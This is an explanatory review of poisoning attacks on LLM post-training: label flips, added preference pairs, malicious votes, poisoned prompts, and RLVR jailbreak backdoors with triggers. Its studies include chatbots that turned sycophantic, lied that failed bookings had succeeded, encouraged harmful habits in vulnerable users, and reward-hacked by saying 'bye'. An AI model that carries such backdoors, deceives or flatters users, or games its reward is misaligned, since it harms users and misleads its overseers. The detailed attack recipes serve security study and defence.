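A clean reward model even gave the poisoned chatbot's answers a slightly higher average score than the clean chatbot's, but a separate classifier flagged a third more harmful answers from the poisoned chatbot. Wang and colleagues describe the safety performance as good, which is fair compared with random flips. A developer with a clean model for comparison could have seen the difference by testing the finished chatbot with a harmfulness classifier. Without the second step, the answers were even longer, but 16.7% of them were harmful.

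The poisoned reward model gave the longer response the higher score in 50.2% of test pairs, compared with 41.5% for the clean model. The flips mostly removed a preference for short responses rather than creating one for long responses, and after PPO the answers were 36% longer.

Wang and colleagues also showed that an attacker who can't edit prompts can still use a trigger that already occurs in the data. They flipped labels only on questions beginning with "How". But a common word makes a much less precise trigger than a rare one. The chatbot gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of "How" questions, but also to 54% of other prompts. The share of harmful answers to other prompts also rose, from 8.5% to 14.3%.

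RankPoison assumes an attacker who can search the whole dataset and flip any label in it. This fits someone who has broken into the developer's storage better than it fits a hired annotator, who sees only a share of the comparisons. The attacker doesn't need the developer's reward model, though, because the attack worked about as well when a public harmfulness classifier replaced it in the second step.

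### The fewest flips that reach an exact target

Unlike these methods, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* looks for the smallest possible attack that makes DPO learn one exact policy from a fixed dataset. It assumes a log-linear policy, for which flipping a label shifts the training gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. If the unpoisoned data has a total gradient of g at the attacker's target policy, training settles there only if the shifts from the flipped labels add up to −g.

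The attacker therefore has to pick numbers from a list so that they add up to a required total. Suppose there is one feature and the available shifts are 2, 3, 7 and 9. The attacker can reach a total of 10 by flipping the second and third labels, but no set of flips gives 8, and the closest totals are 7 and 9. Real comparisons have many features, and the same flips have to produce the required total for every feature. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

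The paper offers two methods for choosing which comparisons to flip. One searches a grid of whole-number combinations and penalizes impossible answers, such as flipping a label twice or a negative number of times. The other is greedy and keeps adding the flip that best matches what remains of the required total. On Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit votes, the greedy method did much better when the comparisons' effects were less alike. Wu and colleagues' attack, by contrast, benefited from near-duplicates. The difference makes sense because near-duplicates have effects in the same direction, which helps an attacker who only wants to promote something but not one who has to hit an exact total.

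There is also a minimum number of flips. If no response's features have a length above 1, the attacker needs at least

|g| / (2β)

flips, where β is the weight of the drift penalty. With |g| = 20 and β = 0.1, that is 100 flips. A smaller β seems to protect the developer, since it weakens every flip. But β also scales the honest data's part of g, so lowering it weakens the honest labels in much the same way. And the bound is exact only for log-linear policies. In a neural network, the effect of a flip changes as training proceeds.

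### Adding pairs to a shared dataset

Collecting comparisons is expensive, so many developers use public datasets. An attacker who can get pairs into one of these can write the responses as well as the labels. Baumgärtner and colleagues used this freedom to make a model talk about a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a positive or negative tone. They had a language model rewrite good responses to mention the subject, and then added three kinds of pair:

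- The rewritten response beats one that people had rejected.
- The rewritten response beats a version with the opposite tone.
- The rejected response beats the version with the opposite tone.

The attack added 3,500 poisoned pairs to the 349,000 in SHP, a rate of 1%, and 2,000 to the 44,000 in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, a rate of 4.6%. The rewritten responses also went into the SFT data, where they made up 5.1% for SHP and 2.3% for Anthropic's dataset. The 1% figure for SHP therefore understates the attack, because the model was also trained to imitate SFT data with a much larger share of poisoned text.

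On average, the poisoned reward models preferred the rewritten responses to the human-preferred originals in 80–95% of cases, depending on the dataset and tone. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed the same. Poisoning caused only part of this preference. A clean reward model trained on SHP already preferred the rewritten responses 65% of the time, perhaps because a language model writes more polished answers than Reddit users do. A clean model trained on Anthropic's data preferred them only 22% of the time, so poisoning accounted for most of the preference there.

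The researchers then trained the policy by best-of-N sampling. For each prompt, the policy generated 32 answers and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest. The attack counted as successful if the share of test prompts that produced the attacker's intended answer trended upward and reached at least 10%. After three rounds, it had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of subject, tone and dataset. With a positive tone, the share reached 95% or more in 10 of the 12 combinations. The attack was much less effective with a negative tone, and in five of those combinations the share was at most 3%.

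The attack worked every time the SFT model already produced the target mention in more than 5.3% of its samples. Best-of-N has the same limit as PPO, since the reward model can only select from answers the policy generates.

The strongest attacks would probably fail in practice because users would soon complain about a chatbot that mentioned Coca Cola in 95% of its answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker might limit the mentions to certain prompts, but they didn't test this.

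### Twenty-two models with the same poison

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared how 22 open models responded to the same attacks, using the ordinary sentence "What do you think?" as a trigger. They trained the models with DPO and left the SFT data clean.

One attack makes a model mention a target (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) when the prompt contains a trigger. In 3% of Anthropic's comparisons, the trigger was added to the prompt and the target was worked into the preferred response. Models trained on the poisoned data mentioned the target more often than models trained on clean data. Averaged over the four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, most poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

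The other attack makes the model worse in one respect when the trigger is present. The attacker poisoned 5% of the comparisons in UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The attacker reversed pairs that differed in the chosen respect but were similar in overall quality, since those reversals look less suspicious. Across the 21 models in an earlier version of the benchmark, the trigger lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points on a 100-point scale, but honesty by at most 12. The gap doesn't prove that honesty is harder to poison, because the scores came from a reward model that may detect unhelpful answers more reliably than dishonest ones.

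Larger models were not consistently safer. These are the average results for the attack that inserts names:

| Model family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Attack success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 |

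Hu and colleagues found that their attack on coding agents grew stronger with model size, but they tested only three sizes of one model family and poisoned pretraining text, not preference data.

The averages also hide large differences between names. With the same trigger and poison rate, Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 86 points more often than a clean model but Tesla only 6 points more often. Changing the trigger had just as large an effect. When Fu and colleagues replaced "What do you think?" with "energy saving mode", the increase in Llama-3-8B's Tesla mentions went from 6 points to 94. A phrase that doesn't fit its surroundings is probably easier for the model to pick out. A model that looks robust in this benchmark may therefore be robust to only one trigger, so its score is a poor reason for a developer to choose it.

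Poisoning models to mention names also made some of them noticeably worse. A judge model rated the clean Qwen-1.5-14B's answers more helpful than the dataset's preferred responses 58% of the time. The rate was only 26% for the version poisoned to mention Trump, tested with the trigger.

### How the effect grows with the poison rate

Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to how often the models mentioned a name:

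log f = a × r + b

Here f is the frequency of the name and r is the poison rate. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B, the fit gave a = 143 and b = −7.4. Without poison, the formula gives a frequency of about 0.06%, and each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. At 3% poison it predicts 4.5%, close to the result in the main test. Across the three models and two names fitted, each extra point multiplied the frequency by 1.8 to 6.2.

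The paper concludes that even a small amount of poison can change behaviour dramatically, but the formula predicts little change at very low poison rates. At a rate of 0.5%, it predicts that Llama-3-8B would mention Tesla about 0.12% of the time, which is double the clean rate but still rare. Because exponential growth is slow at first and steep later, an attacker who already has some access may gain far more from a slight increase than one who starts from nothing. The formula must also fail at high frequencies, since it predicts that Llama-3-8B would mention Trump 189% of the time at 3% poison.

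The planted behaviour also spread to triggers that weren't in the poisoned data. In one experiment, every prompt stated the current year, which was 2022 or 2023 in clean prompts and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness was about 63 for every year up to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. For 2026 and 2027, which weren't in the training data, it was 28 and 32. Fu and colleagues relate this to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once people are using it. A much simpler explanation would also fit the result, which is that the model learned only to give worse answers for later years. Either way, an attacker wouldn't need to know a model's exact release date to plant behaviour that stays hidden until after release.

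### DPO compared with RLHF

Direct preference optimization (DPO) seems easier to corrupt than RLHF with PPO, at least for backdoors. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) produced harmful behaviour in DPO-trained models by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data. They tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. For PPO-based methods, they report that a backdoor requires poisoning at least 4% of the data.

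Sanderson and colleagues, who tried both DPO and PPO on the same models, also found DPO easier to poison when the SFT data was clean. The eightfold gap is hard to trust, though, if the two figures come from different experiments, and 4% is close to the threshold that Rando and Tramèr found for PPO.

PPO doesn't resist every kind of poison. Wu and colleagues promoted a single response through PPO by poisoning only 1% of the labels, and RankPoison made answers longer by poisoning 5%. PPO can easily change answer length because any policy already writes some answers longer than others, whereas a model trained to refuse almost never writes a harmful one. PPO's advantage over DPO therefore probably depends on how rare the attacker's chosen behaviour is before reinforcement learning starts.

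Variants of DPO made less difference. Fu and colleagues tested five methods on Llama-2-7B, with a trigger that made answers less helpful or less harmless. The average drop was 30 points with standard DPO and between 28 and 29 with three of the variants. One of these, rDPO, is designed to tolerate noisy labels, but only random mistakes, and an attacker's labels aren't random. The fourth variant, IPO, limits how far training can overfit the preferences, and reduced the drop to 23 points. But the model's behaviour without the trigger also changed more than it did with standard DPO.

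Theoretical results are less alarming when attackers can only add pairs. Nika and colleagues analysed how many pairs an attacker must add to force a target policy on a system that learns from a fixed dataset. According to the summary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, this number has to grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

For a log-linear policy with the same limit on features as before, one added pair contributes a gradient of norm at most 2β to DPO's training loss. Suppose that, at the attacker's target policy, the honest pairs' average gradient has norm 0.02β. The attacker then needs at least one added pair for every 100 honest ones, so doubling the dataset doubles the minimum number of added pairs. The same reasoning applies to a reward model that is a weighted sum of features, except that its gradients lack the factor β.

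This is consistent with an attack that needs only 0.5% of the data. The amount of poisoned data required can grow in proportion to the dataset and still be a small fraction of it, especially when the honest pairs do little to counteract the poisoned ones, as with a backdoor whose trigger appears in few honest pairs. The arithmetic also assumes that training finds the best policy for the learned rewards. It leaves out the sampling problem that protects PPO, so it can't explain the gap between PPO and DPO.

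### Poison in the supply chain

In all of these experiments, the researchers poisoned their own copies of the preference data and trained their own models, whereas the false "not spam" reports that Google observed at Gmail were real attacks. The experiments measure how much poison is enough, but not how hard it would be to get it into a dataset that a company relies on. In 2024, Wu and colleagues still called practical exploitation an open research question.

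The publicly available safety dataset that Wu's and Wang's teams both used contains about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators. Four dishonest annotators could have poisoned nearly 6% of it, more than most of the attacks above required. Companies often hire annotators through an outsourcing firm, so a developer who downloads such a dataset may know nothing about the people who labeled it. One corrupted dataset can also affect the models of every developer who trains on it.

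Poisoning a coding agent can do more harm than making a chatbot advertise a product, because the agent can run commands that give an attacker control of the user's computer. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues from Microsoft's security research and AI red teams describe how attackers could hijack coding agents through the supply chain for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. They cover poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a partly or fully trained model), either of which can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

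Poison can enter even earlier, during pretraining. The pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues sometimes worked even when the poison made up only 0.0005% of the text. A developer who builds on somebody else's checkpoint could inspect every comparison in their own preference data and find nothing wrong, because the poison was in data they never received.

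## Votes from the public, from Tay to thumbs-up buttons

A developer can vet paid annotators and inspect a dataset before training on it, but has much less control over who talks to a public chatbot. Microsoft learned this after it released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website said the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft deleted the worst of them and then took Tay offline, after less than 16 hours according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

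### What Tay learned and what it repeated

A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Two days after the launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in a blog post. Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in filters and tested Tay on varied groups of users, but some people had exploited a vulnerability the company overlooked. The post did not describe the vulnerability.

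Tay would repeat a sentence if a user asked it to, so some of the worst posts were users' own words. Getting a chatbot to repeat a slur isn't poisoning, because it doesn't change the model. eWeek reported that Tay started by parroting people and later produced its own offensive remarks. Tay could have learned those remarks from users' messages, but they could also have come from its original training data or the conversation it was having at the time. Microsoft's statements don't establish the cause, and a *Wired* article excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* called it near-impossible to determine exactly what went wrong. The case is therefore good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot, but it only weakly supports the claim that they can retrain one in a day.

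### Telling helpers from trolls

In 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to keep learning from conversations with the public. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from honest users ("helpers") while ignoring malicious or careless ones ("trolls").

Their main test used 200 messages, about ten from each user, and each user labelled their own messages as safe or unsafe. Half the users were helpers, and the researchers turned the other half into artificial trolls by reversing 80% of their labels. A classifier trained on all this data misclassified 31% of new messages, compared with 4% when every user was a helper.

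To find the false labels, the researchers trained the classifier on part of the data, had it predict the labels of the rest, and looked for disagreements. They could then remove every example where the user and the classifier disagreed, or remove all the data from users who disagreed with it too often. The best results usually came from doing both:

| Filtering | Trolls who reverse most labels | Trolls who mark everything safe | "Gaslight trolls" |
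|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 8% | 6% | 5% |

A false label is easier to recognise when the same user has given several others. But removing whole users also discards the correct labels that part-time trolls supply, which is probably why that method did worse than the combination. The combination also made mistakes, and against ordinary trolls only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples.

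Gaslight trolls, who write only offensive messages without obvious offensive words and mark them all as safe, defeated every method. The helpers in this test wrote no messages of that kind, so the classifier never saw one with a correct label, and most of the filters made its errors worse. An attacker who plants a backdoor benefits from the same lack of correctly labeled examples.

Ju and colleagues also looked at real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about one in eight of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Considering a user's other messages again made it easier to identify the bad ones. The experiment looked at messages rather than votes, so it provides little evidence about how often people vote dishonestly. An attacker with thousands of accounts could also cast one vote from each, leaving too little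 history to judge any of them by.

### Voting for a falsehood

To poison a chatbot with thumbs-up votes, an attacker first has to get it to write something false, because the votes apply to the chatbot's own answers. Spammers who sent Gmail false "not spam" reports didn't have this problem, since they were voting on emails that spammers had written. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a 2025 study from MIT and IBM, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues found a simple method, in which the attacker gives the model a true sentence and a false one and asks it to choose between them at random. The attacker then upvotes the false sentence or downvotes the true one, depending on which the model chose. If the developer later trains on these votes, the model may start to prefer the falsehood.

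Asking the model to state the falsehood outright and upvoting the answer teaches it almost nothing, because it was already almost certain to give that answer. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability p. Training on an upvote raises log p and pushes the model's preference for the false answer with a strength of 1 − p. The push is 0.5 when p = 0.5 but only 0.01 when p = 0.99, because the probability then has almost no room to rise.

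An answer that the model hardly ever gives has the opposite problem. Each upvote would push hard, but the attacker would rarely have anything to upvote. The average push from upvotes, per attempt, is

p × (1 − p)

which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Random choice therefore gives the attacker the most influence per conversation. It also works on models that follow instructions well. GPT-5 produced the false sentence 43% of the time, and two small open models did so 47% and 68% of the time.

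The model still has to apply what it learned from this strange request to ordinary questions. In the stronger version of the attack, the request therefore ends with the question the attacker wants the model to get wrong. One example was "What is a wag?", which asks about an African animal the researchers had made up.

They tested the attack mainly on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. The training data simulated 2,000 votes, 200 of them (10%) from the attacker. They trained the model with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the false claim about invented animals 5% of the time before the attack and 65% afterwards. Without the question at the end of the request, the figure was 51%. The model chose false financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the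 S&P 500 share index, 34% of the time before the attack and 81% afterwards. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the attack.

The attack also made the model write insecure code. When the researchers asked for programs that fetched data from a website, 60% of the poisoned model's answers turned off the check that the website is genuine, which lets somebody intercept the data.

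### Why the false facts rarely came up

The results for facts were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the invented animals and the financial news. In a preliminary experiment with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false content appeared in 16% of answers. Poisoning that many examples would take 5,000 votes, far more than would be expected from the ordinary user the attack was supposed to require.

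A multiple-choice question supplies the falsehood, and the model only has to choose it over the alternative, whereas in an open answer the model has to produce the falsehood itself. Insecure code is easier to plant because the model can already write the program both ways, and the votes only have to make one of them more likely. Hillel and colleagues offer much the same explanation. Their claim that the poisoned model "systematically prefers" the insecure code is better supported by its open answers than by their two-option test, in which it chose that code 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

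For the open-answer tests, the researchers also cut the learning rate to a fifth of the one used for multiple choice and went through the data three times instead of once, to stop the model from collapsing. The multiple-choice results may therefore depend on harsher training than a developer could use on a working chatbot.

DPO was much harder to attack. With the same data, the poisoned claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. (The wording leaves it unclear whether the 11% is a total or an increase.) The 11% is far below KTO's 65%, though Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. The attack had some effect under DPO, but the experiment doesn't show that the choice of training method makes little difference.

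The ICLR (a machine learning conference) abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* says that a single user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes". One user could certainly cast 200 votes, but it is unclear whether they would matter among millions of others. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 honest ones still raised the rate at which the model chose the false claim to 73%, perhaps because votes on unrelated subjects do little to cancel them. This test was also multiple-choice, and the clean model already chose the false claim a third of the time. For now, the attack looks like a realistic way to shift a model between things it already does, but a poor way to teach it new false facts.

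### Poisoning with prompts alone

Some attackers may be able to poison a model through their prompts alone, without voting, because developers often take the prompts for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF from users. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, looked for prompts containing a politician's name that led a model to write toxic answers which a reward model mistakenly scored highly. If such prompts enter the training data, PPO reinforces the toxic answers, and the model may learn to be toxic whenever the name comes up.

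The attackers had no access to the target model or its reward model, so they searched for these prompts using GPT-2 and a public classifier of offensive tweets. In the stronger version of the attack, they also optimised extra text in each prompt to make the model repeat a chosen toxic sentence. They then added the prompts to a training set of about 4,000 prompts. A 1% poison rate requires only 40 prompts, slightly more than the average of nearly 38 that each InstructGPT customer contributed. For training sets of up to 20,000 prompts, the researchers estimate that two to ten attackers would be enough.

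At that rate, adding the politician's name to a prompt raised the average toxicity score of LLaMA-2 7B's answers from 0.078 to 0.254, an increase of 227%. The simpler attack, which only selected existing prompts, raised toxicity by 26.5%. Without poisoning, the name lowered the score slightly. The test prompts were toxic Wikipedia comments, so they were already likely to provoke a bad answer.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the danger exists whatever reward model a developer uses, and that a hidden compromise is "potentially inevitable". Their experiments can't support that, because the reward models were small public toxicity or sentiment classifiers, which look for offensive or negative wording. A large reward model trained on people's preferences would probably make fewer of the mistakes the attack needs, but it would still make some. PPO also has to sample the toxic answers before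 it can reinforce them, so the attackers put a lot of effort into prompts that draw them out.

### Honest votes that flattered ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

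OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have this effect, even if every vote is sincere. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and users' votes score the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the votes have a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins by 0.4. If the votes' weight rises to 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

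The votes may not have been the only cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of users. But the company says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because some of them relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. Before the release, the company tried the model on a small number of users, measured their votes, preferences and usage, and found that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because the test results were good. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. A troll filter like Ju's wouldn't have helped either, because it looks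 for users who disagree with everyone else, and this problem came from what users had in common.

### When 2% of users are enough

Honest votes can also produce something close to a backdoor. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit they wanted to indulge. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user couldn't see the error.

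When all the simulated users rewarded answers that pleased them in the short term, the chatbot learned within a few rounds of training to encourage drug use and to report that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. The majority's votes didn't prevent this because they came from conversations without the signs of vulnerability, which worked like a trigger even though nobody had planted one.

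This chatbot scored no differently from the original on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training improved the test scores but had little effect on the therapy chatbot's behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of making one, which the filter was worse at spotting.

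All the users in this study were language models, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. Many of the vulnerable users' descriptions also suggested they were gullible, although the targeting persisted when the researchers removed such hints. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real votes would train a chatbot to do this. But it shows that a majority of sensible voters may not protect a vulnerable minority if the model can distinguish between the two groups. Williams and colleagues point out that a malicious user could deliberately use the same effect by voting for harmful behaviour that then appears only for people with a certain profile.

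### What users know that AI judges miss

Users know what they were trying to do, and they often find out whether the answer worked. Developers could respond to poisoning by training on judgments from experts and AI judges instead of users' feedback, but they would lose this information.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much users' complaints help models improve their answers. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which users had complained about an answer, and asked two models to improve it with and without seeing the complaint. An AI judge checked whether each new answer dealt with the problem. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 70% of the problems without the complaint and 89% with it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, fixed 26% without it and 53% with it.

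The researchers then selected the cases where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem. They showed both answers, but not the complaint, to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked which was better. It chose the fixed answer in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. In similar tests on answers with planted errors, the judge tended to favour stylistic changes over corrections of substance. This suggests that a developer who used an AI judge to screen users' feedback would throw out some of the most useful complaints along with the malicious ones.

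A thumbs-down contains much less information than a written complaint. In the test closest to a thumbs-down, the models were told only that the answer was wrong. This raised the share of planted errors they fixed by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. The planted errors were real, so the feedback was always true, but a false "this is wrong" would look exactly the same.

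The real-conversation results are also less certain than the figures suggest. People who checked the AI judge's decisions about which problems had been fixed agreed with it only slightly more often than chance would predict, whereas agreement was high on the planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the feedback to a model while it was writing an answer. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test that. Their case for listening to users is strong, but it applies better to specific complaints than to anonymous votes.

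### Which companies train on votes

OpenAI and Meta have both described training on users' reactions. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to shape its models' behaviour. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction but did not say it would stop using votes. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, add tests for sycophancy, and give more weight to expert testers. These measures would also catch some poisoned models. But OpenAI did not mention malicious voters in either statement, although ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

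In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers in the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart users can add to a message. They argue for using reactions because paid experts may not want what users want. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score closely tracked how many Loves each version received. They combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting chatbots on real users.

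The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, and the researchers varied the weight of the Love reward:

| Weight of the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users tend to add a Love at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When the Love reward had its highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said "bye" in every message to a user who was still talking. Its helpfulness score also fell by 16%, compared with 4% at the lower weight. This was reward hacking even though the users' reactions were honest, and the researchers limited it by keeping the weight low.

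That also limits what an attacker can achieve, but the rarity of Loves helps them. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so an account that loves every answer casts as many Loves as a thousand typical accounts that chat just as much. Han and colleagues also increased the share of loved messages in the training data to 10%, which made a message with a Love over 100 times as likely to be included as one without. Their dataset of a million examples contained 100,000 Loves, so about 1,000 false ones would have made up 1% of them if nothing filtered them out.

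The researchers knew that some feedback was hostile. The reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users rarely react well to them. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers left adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them.

Evidence about other companies is weaker. Chen and colleagues cite a statement by Anthropic that users supply part of its training data, but this doesn't show that the company trains on users' votes.

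Meta's safety reward should make it hard for users' votes to train a chatbot to help with violence, since the votes would have to outweigh a model trained to penalise harmful answers. It offers much less protection against votes for answers that promote a favourite product, repeat a false claim about a company or have a political slant, because those answers can look safe.

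## Automatic checkers and AI judges as the source of reward

Attackers can fake votes and bribe annotators, so a developer may prefer a reward that doesn't depend on human judgments. This is often possible in maths and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on such verifiable rewards.

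### Rewarding answers that beat the average

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to each problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

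The checker usually tests only the final answer or whether the code works, but the advantage applies to every word the policy wrote. Training therefore also makes anything else in a successful answer more likely.

### A correct checker that rewards harmful answers

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson and colleagues call GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", since it has no outside preference labels to flip. But in *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a jailbreak backdoor during this kind of training without altering the checker. They added 200 poisoned problems, roughly 2% of the data, to each of three sets (8,000 maths, 13,000 science and 10,000 programming problems).

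Each poisoned problem combined an ordinary question, which the checker could grade, with a harmful request. The prompt's instructions tied the two together, so a model that refused the harmful request also stopped before answering the question. Refusing earned nothing, while complying and answering the question correctly earned the full reward. The checker graded only the answer to the question, and it graded that correctly.

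Suppose two of eight answers comply and solve the question, and the other six refuse. As in the example above, the advantage is 1.73 for complying and −0.58 for refusing. With enough training, the model learns to comply when those instructions appear, so they work as the trigger.

The attack fails if the model refuses every time, because all the advantages are then zero. It also fails under PPO if the model always refuses. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues tried candidate problems on other open models and kept those with mixed results. Without the check that a candidate had produced answers that were both correct and harmful, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%.

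These are the results for training on maths. The safety score measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and higher is better:

| Model | Attack success, original model | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training | Safety score without trigger, clean training | Safety score without trigger, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 32.5 | 32.1 |
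| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 37.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 22.6 | 22.1 |

A developer would have had trouble noticing the attack from the finished model's scores. Poisoning changed maths accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, and it changed the safety score less than ordinary training did. Clean maths training alone lowered Llama-3-8B's safety score from 27.6 to 22.6.

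The attack success figures overstate the attack's effect for two reasons. An attack counted as successful if any of eight answers was harmful. The comparison with the original model also seems uneven. The paper defines attack success as measured with the trigger, but the 13.9% reported for the original Qwen2.5-7B matches that model's average without the trigger. With the trigger, it averaged about 23% across the three benchmarks. The trigger's instructions therefore cause some of the increase even without poisoning, though poisoning still accounts for most of it.

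The backdoor also spread to harmful tasks for agents and to harmful code, where the attack success rate for the smallest Qwen model was 82%, compared with 39% for a backdoor planted through SFT. This fits Rando and Tramèr's finding that reinforcement learning makes a backdoor generalise, but the comparison is confounded because the SFT backdoor's trigger was a single meaningless word rather than a set of instructions.

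Four existing defences lowered the attack success rate by only about 10% on average. Reading the training data would probably work much better, because every poisoned problem contains long instructions and a harmful request that look out of place among maths problems. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that long triggers are easier to detect.

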